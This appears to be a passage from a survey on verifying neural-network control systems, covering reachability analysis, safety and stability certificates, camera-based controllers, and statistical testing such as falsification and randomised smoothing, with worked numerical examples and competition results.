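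Errors can grow quickly when a tool repeats this. Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the network sets u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true set halves at each step, so after ten steps it extends only from about −0.001 to 0.001. But a tool that passes on only the limits of u, −0.5 and 0.5, discards the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. It therefore computes that the next state is between −1.5 and 1.5. The enclosure grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and after ten steps it is about 58 times its original size.

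Zonotopes avoid this by keeping the shared symbols. If x = e₁, then u = −0.5e₁ and the next state is 0.5e₁, which is exact. With a real network, the bounds have some slack. If the tool can bound u only to within 0.05, the next state is 0.5e₁ + 0.05e₂, which lies between −0.55 and 0.55. Each later step halves the enclosure's radius and adds 0.05, so the enclosure settles at about ±0.1 while the true set keeps shrinking. This is enough to prove that x stays below 1, but not that x gets within 0.01 of zero.

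The plant needs similar care because its equations usually contain sines, products and other nonlinear functions. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that covers the error. If an angle θ is between −1 and 1, sin θ is within 0.0084 of θ − θ³/6. If θ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the error is at most 0.0003, about a thirtieth as much. When a proof fails, a tool can therefore often make it succeed by splitting the starting set and following each part separately. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the shared symbols.

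*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early closed-loop tools often had large over-approximation errors. Tran and Xiang describe one of these tools, Verisig, which rewrites the network as part of the plant and passes the result to Flow*, an existing tool for physical systems.

Another remedy is to treat several steps as one problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability, by contrast, starts again from an enclosure at every step. The combined problem keeps more of the dependence between steps, but it contains a copy of the network for each step, so ten steps with a 300-unit network involve 3,000 units.

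In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to make such problems manageable with the methods that made α,β-CROWN fast. They enclose the plant's equations between linear pieces and add these to the same graph as the network, so that they can propagate linear bounds through both over many time steps. When the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits either an undecided unit or the range of a state variable. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, which they describe as either too imprecise or unable to handle large networks.

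### The 2026 ARCH competition

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs a yearly friendly competition that tests these tools on the same hardware without ranking them. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Some of the results listed by Sasaki and colleagues appear below, where a time means that the tool proved the specification.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
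|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result | undecided |

The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors and 12 state variables, including its position, speed and tilt. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units has to bring it to a set height within five seconds and hold it there. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting positions and speeds within 0.004 of zero, but the benchmark allows 0.4. Because six variables vary, JuliaReach's proof covers only one trillionth of the required volume.

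In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another and must keep below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this limit, which is the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The small margin probably contributes too. At the nearest corner of the starting region, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396, so a slightly wider enclosure exceeds the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities.

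The navigation benchmark compares two ways of training the same controller, which has six seconds to drive a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in trial runs. The other was trained with robust training, which adjusts the weights using whole sets of states instead of single ones. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first. CROWN-Reach verified it only six times faster, but it too needed far fewer pieces, 25 instead of 640. Training for verifiability can therefore matter more than the choice of tool.

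The fourth tool, immrax, handled six of the problems, but it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals, which can change the answer. For example, the other three tools proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds swings a pendulum into the required range. With continuous control, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both answers are correct for their own version of the system.

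Tools can also show that a system violates its specification. All three tools in the table found a violation for a simplified aeroplane, and JuliaReach found it with one simulation run, started at the highest permitted value of every variable. CORA and JuliaReach compute an enclosure around each such run, so rounding in the simulation can't produce a false alarm.

All of these networks are small, with at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers. The solved problems were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. The difficulty seems to come largely from how many times the controller acts. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof about ten seconds covers 500 steps. The pole and cart must end up within 0.001 of their targets, which leaves very little slack. CORA proved this only after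 shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

### Proofs with no time limit

A reachability proof that covers five seconds doesn't show what happens after that. Sometimes reachability can remove this time limit by itself. If the enclosure after some step fits inside the one before it, the system can never leave the earlier enclosure, because the same argument applies to every later step. In the example above, every state between −1 and 1 moves to somewhere between −0.55 and 0.55, so a single step proves that x stays within ±1 for ever. Often no enclosure fits inside the previous one, and engineers turn to certificate functions.

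A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and separates the safe runs from the unsafe set. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state;
- B is zero or negative at every starting state;
- wherever B is exactly zero, the motion of the system makes it fall.

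For a run to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero. But B always falls when it is at zero, so this can't happen.

Suppose, for example, that ẋ = u and that the network's output u is always within 0.1 of −x. The system starts between −1 and 1, and the unsafe states are those at least 2 away from zero. The function B = x² − 2 is at least 2 at the unsafe states and at most −1 at the starting states. It changes at a rate of 2xu and equals zero at x = ±1.41. At x = 1.41 the control is at most −1.31, so B falls at a rate of at least 3.7, and the same holds at x = −1.41. This proves that the system is safe for all time without following any individual run, and it uses the network's behaviour at only two states.

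A Lyapunov function V is used to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state).

V is like an energy that the system keeps losing, and V can reach zero only at the target, so the system has to end up there.

One example is a system with two state variables, x and y, in which the next x is 1.5y and the next y is 0.3x. From the point (0, 1) it moves to (1.5, 0), which is further from zero, and then to (0, 0.45). The function V = x² + 3y² falls at every step, because its next value, 0.27x² + 2.25y², is at most three quarters of its current value.

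Verifiers usually check such a condition over a box of states, but the system can leave the box even if the condition holds throughout it. Suppose the check covers only x and y between −1 and 1. V falls everywhere in the box, but the point (0, 1) moves to (1.5, 0), which is outside the box and hasn't been checked. Li and colleagues therefore prove stability only for states in the box with V below some level ρ, and also require the next state to stay in the box. In the example, ρ = 1 works. If x² + 3y² is below 1, then y is below 0.58, the next x is below 0.87, and the next V is again below 1.

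This leaves a single inequality to prove over a box, which has the same form as a question about a network alone. Li and colleagues combine the plant, the controller and V in one graph and pass it to the verifier α,β-CROWN. For continuous-time systems, the proof also requires the slope of V, so the verifier adds that calculation to the graph and bounds the slope too.

Close to the target, both V and its rate of fall approach zero, and even very tight bounds can't show that V is still falling. Proofs for continuous systems therefore usually leave out a small region around the target. They show that the system enters this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly at the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also proves that the system settles there, for a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. Near the target the equations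 are almost linear, and a standard calculation shows that small deviations die out. The solver dReal proves the Lyapunov conditions for the rest of the chosen region.

### Finding the certificate

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how a second network can serve as the certificate, so nobody has to find V or B by hand. A learner trains this network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. A verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and trains the network again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid. The learner doesn't need to be reliable, because the certificate's validity depends only on the verifier's proof.

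In the last example, the learner might begin with V = x² + y². The verifier would return the counterexample (0, 1), where V rises from 1 to 2.25. The learner has to give y² more weight to remove this violation, and the proof succeeds with a weight of 3. The same loop can adjust the controller along with the certificate.

Li and colleagues note that the loop typically needs specially designed starting weights and that the result can still be hard to verify. Each counterexample is a single point, so the learner may fix that point but leave the states around it in violation. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) instead gives the learner whole regions where its certificate may fail. This method trained faster on every benchmark, certified larger regions, and succeeded on complex tasks where training on single points had failed. One of the resulting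 certificates helped a real vehicle avoid obstacles.

Certified training, described earlier for image classifiers, works here too. Li and colleagues report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, it produced a model five times faster to verify than the one from the counterexample loop. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do without a separate verifier. They pass zonotopes through the certificate during training and penalise the worst value each condition could take. A total penalty of zero proves that all three barrier conditions hold. The third condition is the hardest, because the states where B is zero change whenever the weights do. After each update, the program splits up the state space again and discards every part where B certainly can't be zero.

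Designing the certificate to meet some conditions automatically can also leave less to prove. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) builds the certificate from types of network that are positive away from the target whatever their weights are. It then uses mixed-integer programming to check the remaining conditions, such as the fall in V, for a pendulum and a path-following system. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses a ReLU network as the certificate and checks in parallel the regions where the network is linear, using the plant's exact equations instead of an approximation.

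Most published examples are still small. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) attributes this largely to the general-purpose logic solvers that many methods use, which scale poorly to deep networks. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scales much better.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function normally proves that a system settles at one target, but a delivery drone has to follow a different path on every trip. Contraction is a more suitable property to prove for the drone. A system is contracting if any two of its runs get steadily closer together, so if one run is the planned path, a drone that starts nearby will converge on it. For example, if the next state is 0.5x plus a planned input, where x is the current state, the distance between two runs with the same inputs halves at each step, whatever the inputs are.

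In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a second network that defines how to measure distance. The drone they control has ten state variables, so the condition for contraction involves a 10-by-10 matrix at every state. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 100 entries. Trying every combination of limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) checks, but a theorem from 1994 shows that 1,024 are enough.

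The form of the formula also affects whether the proof succeeds. In a one-variable example from the same paper, the proof succeeds if the formula's value is never above zero. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1.5 for one version of the formula and exactly 0 for another, although the two are algebraically equal. The first bound is looser because that version uses the same uncertain quantities more often, and interval bounds treat each use as independent, as they did with x and u above.

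Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. This is a large region for a ten-variable system, but the guarantee is fairly weak. The learned distance to the path is guaranteed to shrink by only about 10% per second. Ordinary distance, measured across all ten variables, could at first grow as much as sevenfold and might take 20 seconds to fall back to its starting value.

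The proof also holds only while the drone stays in the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that it will. In some of their simulations, the drone left the region, although the controller brought it back. They don't yet limit the control commands, although real motors have a maximum power.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, blocking the last action before the accident is often too late to prevent it. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, no command can prevent the crash, and the mistake happened earlier. Retraining may fix that mistake, but it changes the whole network and can introduce new ones.

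Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and use one fixed action in each. The program follows the reachable set forwards until part of it is about to become unsafe, then looks for a different action at that step. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe way to continue for two steps, then three, and so on. Different repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver has to find one choice that satisfies all of them. The program returns either a certified controller or "unknown".

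On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took about 19 seconds when the program was given only that collisions are unsafe and that full braking is the action to try, and 2 seconds when it was also given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. With this fuller information, repeated retraining and checking took 25 seconds with one verifier and about half an hour with another. Retraining changed 97% and 48% of the controllers' behaviour by the paper's measure, compared with 8% for ReachECO.

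The method also certified three controllers for a version of the docking task that the competition tools could not solve. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed only 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. These controllers are of a different type from the competition's, so the result doesn't settle the competition problem.

A third test shows how hard it can be to interpret a failed proof. A controller for a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 random runs, but the reachable set touched the unsafe set after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Random runs almost never visit several of the repaired regions. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the enclosure may have been too loose. An engineer may not need to know which explanation is correct if the repaired controller performs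 equally well.

Kresse and colleagues say the most important remaining problem is scaling to systems with more variables. ReachECO also can't patch an ordinary neural network, because such a network doesn't have one fixed action per cell.

### What every proof assumes about the plant

All of these results are about the equation ẋ = f(x, u), which the real machine may not follow. The aeroplane model in the ARCH competition has a mass of 1 and gravity of 1, and its aerodynamic forces are part of the controls. The model is a useful test for verification software, but a proof about it would show little about a particular aircraft.

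Small changes to the model can reverse the result, as they did for the pendulum and do in the competition's benchmark for vertical collision avoidance. In the benchmark, an aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and a network issues advisories, such as "do not descend", that leave the pilot some choice of acceleration. If the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second and the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted range, CORA proves that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings them closest, CORA finds a violation. The full specification covers every sequence of choices, so even a controller that passes both tests might fail if the pilot mixes the two strategies.

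Engineers can include some uncertainty in the model. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition in which a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, may raise V by up to ν at each step. The system can't leave the region V ≤ ρ as long as ν is at most κρ, because at the edge of the region V would fall by at least κρ without the disturbance. Suppose the next state is 0.5x plus a gust, and V is the distance from zero. Then κ is 0.5, and a system that starts within 1 of zero stays there if gusts are at most 0.5. A gust of 0.6 can push the state from 1 to 1.1, which is outside the region, so the guarantee depends on the estimate of the strongest gust.

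The model of the physical system may itself be learned. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a small ReLU network replaces a drone's equations of motion so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A stability proof then applies to the learned model. To extend it to the original equations, someone would have to bound the difference between the two and treat that difference as a disturbance. Even the original equations only approximate a real drone. The iron-ball controller raises the same issue, because its model of the ball comes from data.

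*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that most methods for learning barrier functions together with a controller assume full knowledge of the system. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, discusses the method of Teuber and colleagues as an alternative. This method makes the network easier to replace, since a new one only has to respect the limits already proved safe. However, those limits still come from a model of the physical system.

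Most of these proofs also assume that the controller reads the exact state. If a speed sensor can be wrong by at most half a metre per second, a tool can widen the set of inputs to the network by that amount and leave the rest of the analysis unchanged. Nobody can state the possible error so simply for a controller that relies on a camera.

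## What can be proved when the system sees through a camera?

The image from an aircraft's camera depends on the aircraft's position, but also on the light, the weather and the tyre marks on the tarmac. The controller therefore receives the image h(x, e) instead of the state x, where e stands for everything else about the scene, and nobody has a formula for h.

The safety property still concerns x, but verification also requires knowing which images the controller might receive at each position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, for a taxiing aircraft, this would mean defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

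### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues studied a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The runway edges are 10 metres from the centre line.

A generator trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, stands in for the camera. It was trained as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from the originals while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The generator takes four numbers: the position, the heading, and two "latent variables" that vary the picture at a fixed position, for instance by changing how much of a centre-line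 dash is visible.

The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so Katz and colleagues joined the two into one network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. The image is now a layer in the middle, so a verifier works with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. That is one fewer input than an ACAS Xu network has, and few enough that the verifier can easily split the input ranges. The joined network has about 203,000 parameters and is now a VNN-COMP benchmark, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

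The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier based on zonotopes and branch and bound finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. For initial heading errors below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line and then stops changing, so the aircraft stays there permanently. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, probably because it has too little room to turn.

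This result depends on large simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers), while the verified controller reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 (128 numbers). Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a simpler one that imitates it. They then cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. This correction was sensible, but it means that they chose the set of images partly after seeing their initial verification results.

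An engineer could therefore claim that this controller keeps the aircraft on the runway for every image this generator can produce within that range. To extend the claim to real camera images, the engineer would need separate evidence that the generator covers them.

### Images that the generator cannot produce

A proof about a generator doesn't cover images that the generator can't produce. This limit matters on the same runway, where Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) tested a network that steers an aircraft using full-size colour images (*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*). They rendered simulator images on a grid of positions and headings, recorded the network's steering angle for each, and worked backwards to find the starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway.

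In one of these failures, the network's estimates followed a painted marking at the side of the runway instead of the centre line, and the aircraft steered off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from the same starting point at night, when the marking was too dark to make out. Elsewhere on the runway, the night-time images caused failures because the centre line was poorly lit. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking.

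This doesn't refute the earlier proof, which concerns a different network that reads much smaller images. But a generator trained on images of 200 metres of runway at one time of day is unlikely to produce darkness or a marking from another stretch, so a proof based on it could easily miss the failures they cause.

Katz and colleagues anticipated the objection and measured how well their generator covers its training images. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce. Even in the worst match, the two images differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. For another generator, which they rejected, the generated image in the worst match lacked large parts of a centre-line dash.

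This check can detect a generator that leaves out part of its training data, but not anything missing from the data itself. Even when a generated image closely matches a real one, the small difference between them can have a large effect on a network. If every real image were within some distance r of a generated one, a verifier could allow any change of size up to r to each generated image, and the proof would cover the real images too. Katz and colleagues leave this kind of combination to future work, and someone would still have to justify r for images that nobody has recorded.

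Better generators narrow the gap. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give each latent variable a physical meaning, such as the lighting, and a stated range. An engineer can then say the proof covers a range of lighting conditions instead of abstract numbers. On taxiing images not used in training, their generator scored 0.904 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.849 for a generator of the same size from the Katz study.

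Akinwande and colleagues also tested their verification method on a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. With an older greyscale generator, they decided all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464, but this took 1,043 hours of GPU time. The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification* had left 3,868 cells undecided with the same generator. With their own colour generator, Akinwande and colleagues have decided 8,175 cells so far. For the colour test, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based network with a convolutional one because attention is still much slower to verify.

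All of this work uses simulated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. A more faithful generator makes the proof more relevant to the real system, but how relevant has to be measured.

### Measuring how often the network is wrong

Engineers can avoid modelling images by measuring the network's errors instead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer Boeing network that reads full-size colour images of a taxiway. The analysis replaces both the camera and the network with a table of error rates.

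The error rates come from 11,108 labelled images that Boeing supplied. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's position into five bands across the taxiway and its heading into left, straight and right. The network estimated the heading as follows:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
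| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between a fixed set of states. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the table, the controller steers left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to a new band or heading. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns too far, within a given number of steps.

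For example, suppose the aircraft is in the outermost band on the right and pointing straight ahead. The network placed the aircraft in the centre in 24% of images from this band, and it estimated a leftward heading in 30.4% of images with a straight heading. If both errors happen together, the controller steers right to correct the heading, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model treats the two errors as independent, so the chance of both in a single step is 0.24 × 0.304, or about 7%.

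This method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs, but those outputs come from a sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals, but couldn't get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

The method also assumes that the images in operation are drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample. But real errors often persist from one image to the next. If each image has a 10% chance of error and only two errors in a row are dangerous, the chance of danger over two images is 1% when errors are independent, but closer to 10% when they are caused by glare that lasts for both images.

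In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much the mix of images matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a separate table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The results below are for 40 steps, with at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight.

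| Light | Worst-case chance of leaving the safe region |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Using a separate table for each condition fixes this only for the conditions that someone has identified and collected images of.

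An engineer could claim from these results that the aircraft has at most a 3% chance of an error over 40 steps, if the light is bright and the images resemble Boeing's. The generator-based proof rules out all failures, but only for generated images and a much smaller network. The measured approach uses the network Boeing built, but a 3% risk is far too high for an aircraft in service, and any change in conditions could raise it.

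### Working out which errors are harmless

The people who train a perception network also need to know how accurate it has to be. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start by assuming the network may output anything, then work backwards through the controller and the aircraft's motion to find which estimates could lead to an accident.

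In their simplest model, the position and the heading each have three possible values, so there are nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right. Three estimates are safe:

- right of centre, heading right (the correct answer);
- right of centre, heading straight;
- in the centre, heading right.

All three outputs make the controller turn left, so any of them is acceptable. The other six make it go straight on or turn right, which can take the aircraft off the taxiway. Boeing has used requirements like this one to help specify what its network must do. They are easier to meet than a requirement to be right every time, and they still rule out the dangerous errors.

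A requirement like this is often called a perception contract. If the network meets it, the rest of the proof uses standard methods for systems without learned components. But Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a network verifier can't check the contract. The contract compares the network's estimate with the aircraft's true position, and no formula gives the true position for every possible image. Engineers can only test the contract on labelled images, so the final claim rests partly on proof and partly on test results.

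Mitra and colleagues also describe a program that searches for a contract strict enough for the safety proof that fits the recorded errors as closely as possible. If no contract fits well enough, the engineers narrow the operating conditions and try again. For an automated landing system, they found ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the system could land safely.

Checking the contract during operation is harder, because the aircraft's true position is unknown. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a monitor that uses only the network's estimates. The controller's commands depend only on these estimates, so given a known starting point, the monitor can compute where the commands will take the aircraft. In the simplest model, the monitor needs only seven states and guarantees safety. But the guarantee holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts, and the chance that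 the monitor intervenes approaches 100% as the aircraft keeps taxiing.

### Verifying changes to a particular image

A more modest goal is to prove, for one labelled photograph, that the network still works when the scene changes in a specific way. This is local robustness with a more realistic set of inputs. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.01 on half of 3,000 pixels and −0.01 on the other half. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 doesn't change its weighted sum. If each pixel could change by up to 0.1 independently, the sum could change by as much as 3. A verifier that models the pixels as changing together can therefore prove things that would be false for arbitrary changes of the same size.

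Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, apply this idea to networks that locate keypoints, which are landmarks such as points on a parked aeroplane. Other software can use the keypoints to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation. Earlier methods bounded each keypoint's error separately, whereas Luo and Liu bound the errors jointly.

Suppose the software estimates distance from the apparent wingspan and can tolerate an error of up to 2 pixels in it. If both wing tips shift 3 pixels to the right, the wingspan and the distance estimate don't change. Separate limits would reject this harmless shift, because they would have to keep each wing tip within 1 pixel to guarantee that the wingspan error stays within 2. A joint specification can allow it by limiting the difference between the two wing tips' errors.

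The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, and the brightest pixel gives the keypoint's location. Luo and Liu first compute a zonotope that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the permitted images. A mixed-integer program then searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose brightest pixels break the joint limit. If there are none, the network is provably robust; otherwise the answer is "unknown". Luo and Liu report that their method often succeeds under strict error limits where separate checks fail.

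The permitted images are all the blends of the original photograph with a set of altered copies. This works well for brightness, because blending a photograph with a brighter copy gives a brightness in between. It works less well for movement. Blending a photograph with a shifted copy gives a double exposure instead of the image a camera would record halfway through the shift, so a proof about the blends may not cover the real intermediate images. Verifiers can model camera movement more directly, as in VNN-COMP's indoor benchmark, although some of the movements there were tiny.

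Proofs of this type could also help with perception contracts. Changing the brightness of a taxiway photograph doesn't change the aircraft's true position, so the contract allows the same estimates at every brightness. A verifier could then prove that the network meets the contract throughout a stated range of brightness, but only for that one view of the taxiway.

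## What can testing and statistics guarantee where proof fails?

Nobody can write down every image an aircraft's camera might take, but engineers can run the aircraft and count its failures. This works for a network of any size, but the guarantee is weaker than a proof because it puts an upper bound on the failure rate without ruling failure out. The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

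### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ = 3/n. A higher rate would make n hours without a failure even less likely, so engineers who observe such a run can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure in n test hours raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the test would have to last 58% longer. Testing is practical for more modest targets, such as a rate below one in 10,000 hours, which can be shown in less than two weeks by running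 a hundred vehicles day and night without a failure.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to expect. Someone who starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible should, after n hours without a failure, give only a 50% chance that the next n hours will also be free of failures.

The calculation is valid only if the failure rate stays constant, so changing the software restarts the count of failure-free hours unless engineers can show that the change did no harm. Someone must also notice every failure, and the test conditions must match those in service. Suppose a vehicle fails once in 100,000 hours in clear weather and once in 100 hours in snow. It has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 hours in clear weather without a failure, which would give an upper limit of 3 failures per 10,000 hours. Its failure rate in snow is about 33 times that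 limit.

### Using simulation to find failures

Simulated tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, but random simulation finds rare failures slowly. In the hardest case that Bak and Tran checked for ACAS Xu, about one random run in 21 million ended in a near collision, so a tester would need about 63 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Falsification searches for failures instead of running tests at random. Each run gets a score, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, and the search changes the starting conditions to lower the score. Scenic, a language developed at the University of California, Berkeley, lets a tester describe a family of scenes in a few lines, for example a car parked near the kerb at a slight random angle. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, picks scenes from the family, runs them in a simulator, checks each run against the specification and uses the scores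 to choose the next scenes.

In 2020, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied Scenic and VerifAI to TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network. Their Scenic program varied the time of day, the weather, and the aircraft's starting position and heading in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to settle close to the centre line and stay there. VerifAI found conditions in which it strayed far from the line or left the runway. The team grouped the failures, ran further tests to confirm their causes, which included shadows, and retrained the network on new simulated images. Retraining removed several types of failure and improved the network's overall performance.

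Such a search is designed to find failures, so the number it finds isn't a failure rate. Adaptive stress testing partly accounts for probability by searching for the most likely route to a failure. At each moment, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely choices. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution, and either one gust of four standard deviations or four gusts of 1.5 would cause a crash. The second route is about 33 times as likely, so the algorithm should favor it. Researchers developed the method on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

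Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate itself. Suppose a system fails only in gusts that occur in one run in a million. A tester could make these gusts 10,000 times more common and count each failure as a ten-thousandth of one. In 10,000 runs, this would produce about 100 failures and an estimate accurate to within about 10%, whereas ordinary sampling would probably produce no failures. Another technique, splitting, saves runs that come close to failure and restarts many copies from there. If a run must pass through six stages to fail, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each, about 6,000 partial runs can measure a one-in-a-million risk.

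Importance sampling can also mislead. If the tester makes strong gusts more common but the system also fails in fog, the estimate leaves out the fog failures and may still look precise. No sampling method can find a failure that the simulator can't produce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how engineers checked a robot arm for catching space debris against 20 requirements, in simulation and on a physical test rig. The limits of the real hardware affected some requirements that the arm had appeared to meet in simulation.

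### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to guarantee local robustness, even for networks far too large for exact verification. It builds a new classifier from an existing network. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies and adds random noise to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It then runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label.

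Let pA be the probability that the network gives the commonest label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change for any image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

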